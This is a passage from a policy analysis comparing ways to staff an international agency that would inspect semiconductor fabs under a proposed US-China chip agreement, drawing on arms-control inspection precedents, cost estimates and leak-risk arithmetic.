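There is a lot of precedent for rivals inspecting each other. Andersson Sundén and colleagues examined 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015. Bilateral treaties used party-on-party inspectors, employed by the states themselves, 95 percent of the time, and institutional inspectors, who work for an international body, 4.9 percent of the time. Multilateral treaties used institutional inspectors 47.4 percent of the time.

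If those percentages cover all 99 mechanisms, the only whole numbers that fit are 58 of 61 bilateral mechanisms and 18 of 38 multilateral ones. So even among multilateral mechanisms, slightly more than half used no institutional inspectors. Because the data count mechanisms, a treaty with six of them weighs more than a treaty with one. The figures describe what negotiators chose and don't measure which kind of inspector was better at catching cheating.

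A chip agreement would not fit this data neatly. The draft by Scher and colleagues gives the United States and China vetoes, so the politics would be largely bilateral, but many of the fabs are in Taiwan and South Korea.

Paired teams could work for fabs inside the two countries. Suppose ten of the agency's 30 sites are there, five in each country. Monthly five-day visits by teams of four would require 2,400 inspector-days a year. Each side would supply 12 inspectors, including three process specialists such as lithography engineers, and each inspector would work 100 field days a year. Either country could find three such specialists, and neither would have to persuade the other that its engineers were neutral. Reciprocity would also discourage refusals, as under New START.

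The American and Chinese teams would not be equally good at inspecting each other's fabs. China has no EUV scanners in commercial production, so a SMIC engineer would be weakest at the American fabs that matter most. American engineers would have an easier time at a Chinese DUV fab, since Intel also spent years using DUV to expose the same layer several times before it adopted EUV. Beijing could reasonably complain that American inspectors would catch more than its own.

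Chinese inspectors could also learn more from American fabs than Argentine and Brazilian inspectors could from each other's facilities. Argentina and Brazil had nuclear industries of roughly similar ability, whereas Chinese chipmakers are trying to catch up with American ones. American export law is designed to keep Chinese engineers out of fabs like Intel's, and there is no solution to this in ABACC's history.

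The best American precedent avoided the problem by keeping inspectors outside the factory. Under the 1987 missile treaty, thirty Americans lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for 13 years and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. The arrangement outlasted the Soviet Union. But watching a factory gate works much less well for wafers than for missiles.

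Paired teams would make things worse in Taiwan and South Korea. Taipei would be letting in Chinese government inspectors without gaining the right to send its own to Shanghai. It would be better for an international agency to inspect those fabs, perhaps with one American and one Chinese observer who could watch the team but see none of the fab's records. Institutional inspectors would also suit the fabs because a fab needs instruments on its machines between visits, and in the Uppsala data these inspectors used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as inspectors sent by one party to check another.

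### How the four models compare

The table scores each model for fab inspection from 1 (poor) to 5 (good). Competence is the ability to spot a false record at an advanced fab, and acceptability is the willingness of states and fab owners to let the inspectors in. The scores are judgments based on the records above, and other people could easily score most of them a point higher or lower.

| Model | Competence | Availability | Independence | Acceptability |
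|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent staff with a seven-year cap | 3 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Secondment | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Roster | 4 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Paired national teams | 3 | 4 | 1 | 4 in the United States and China, 1 elsewhere |

Permanent staff score only 3 for competence because their knowledge of production goes out of date, and the cap on length of service removes them once they are good at inspecting. Secondees and roster members score higher because they can come straight from a fab, although UNSCOM's experience suggests that the quality of secondees would decline over time.

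The roster's score of 2 for availability may be harsh, since nobody knows how many test-ban inspectors would come if called. The roster scores better on acceptability because a long list gives a government more people to choose from. If China refused 20 of 90 roster members, the agency would still have 70 and would hardly be affected.

Adding up the rows would be a mistake because the same score can matter more for one staffing model than for another. Paired teams score 1 for independence, but that matters much less when everyone knows whom each inspector works for and the other side has inspectors too. The same score for a secondee, who is supposed to be neutral, could ruin the agency.

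### A small core and a screened roster

The obvious compromise is to do as UNMOVIC did and combine a permanent core, for continuity, with a roster for scarce skills. In the illustrative case, the agency could employ all 54 generalists and six of the 18 process specialists, with those six supplying 600 of the 1,800 specialist days. If each roster member worked 20 days a year, or four visits, 60 members could supply the other 1,200.

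Screening for the roster would have to exclude anyone who still works for a chipmaker. An engineer who inspected TSMC in June and returned to Samsung in July would take TSMC's latest scrap rates with her. A cooling-off period wouldn't help, because she would inspect every three months and have to start a new one each time. The roster would consist mainly of people who had retired, moved to a university or left the industry.

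There might be just enough former scanner workers to serve as part-time inspectors. Suppose that 2 percent of the roughly 20,000 people who work with scanners leave the industry each year. About 2,000 would then have left in the past five years and still know fairly recent technology. If one in 20 of them would inspect for four weeks a year, and governments refused a third of those, 67 would remain. All three proportions are guesses. If only a quarter of the 67 knew EUV, those 17 or so people could make 68 visits a year, one for each week they worked. Recusal would also keep any former TSMC engineers out of TSMC's fabs.

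The mixed design would cost about $1.1 million a year more than an all-permanent staff. Eighteen permanent specialists at $156,000 each would cost $2.8 million a year. In the mixed design, six permanent specialists would cost about $0.9 million, and 1,200 roster days at an assumed $1,000 a day would add $1.2 million. Retired engineers often work as consultants, so the agency would also have to pay them to turn down work from chip companies. A retainer of $30,000 each would add $1.8 million, for a total of $3.9 million. However, the mixed design would require only six engineers to give up their careers, instead of 18.

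A roster's weakest point is what its members do between inspections. A permanent inspector lives near headquarters and sees her colleagues every week, while a roster member spends 48 weeks a year at home, probably near her old fab, among former colleagues and within reach of her government. The terms of her retainer can prohibit consulting contracts, but they can't prevent social contact with people who still work at a chipmaker such as Samsung.

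More people would also have secrets to leak. If each specialist had a 1 percent chance of leaking something serious in a given year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 17 percent with 18 specialists and 48 percent with 66. The 1 percent is invented for illustration, and a roster member who makes four visits a year has less to leak than a permanent inspector who makes 20. But TSMC's managers would still notice that nearly four times as many outside specialists had confidential knowledge of some company's fab.

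The agency could reduce the harm by sending each roster member to only one company's fabs for a year or two at a time. She would then know one company's secrets instead of five, and the permanent specialists would make comparisons between companies. She might become too friendly with that company's engineers, so the agency would have to keep each assignment short.

Governments might still refuse to accept the roster. The six permanent specialists could then make 120 visits a year on their own, enough for one to visit each of the 30 sites every three months. In the other months, generalists would run the log-checking software and send anything odd to headquarters. This would be much weaker than monthly specialist visits because some wafers could leave the fab between visits, though the specialist could still question their records.

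Six permanent specialists would also be a small core because they would have to check the software, train the roster and write the difficult reports as well as inspect. Similar demands led to competition within UNMOVIC for its veterans. With nine permanent specialists, the agency would need only 45 roster members and could still visit each site every two months if the roster failed. It should hire permanent specialists whenever it can find good ones and use the roster for skills it can't get otherwise.
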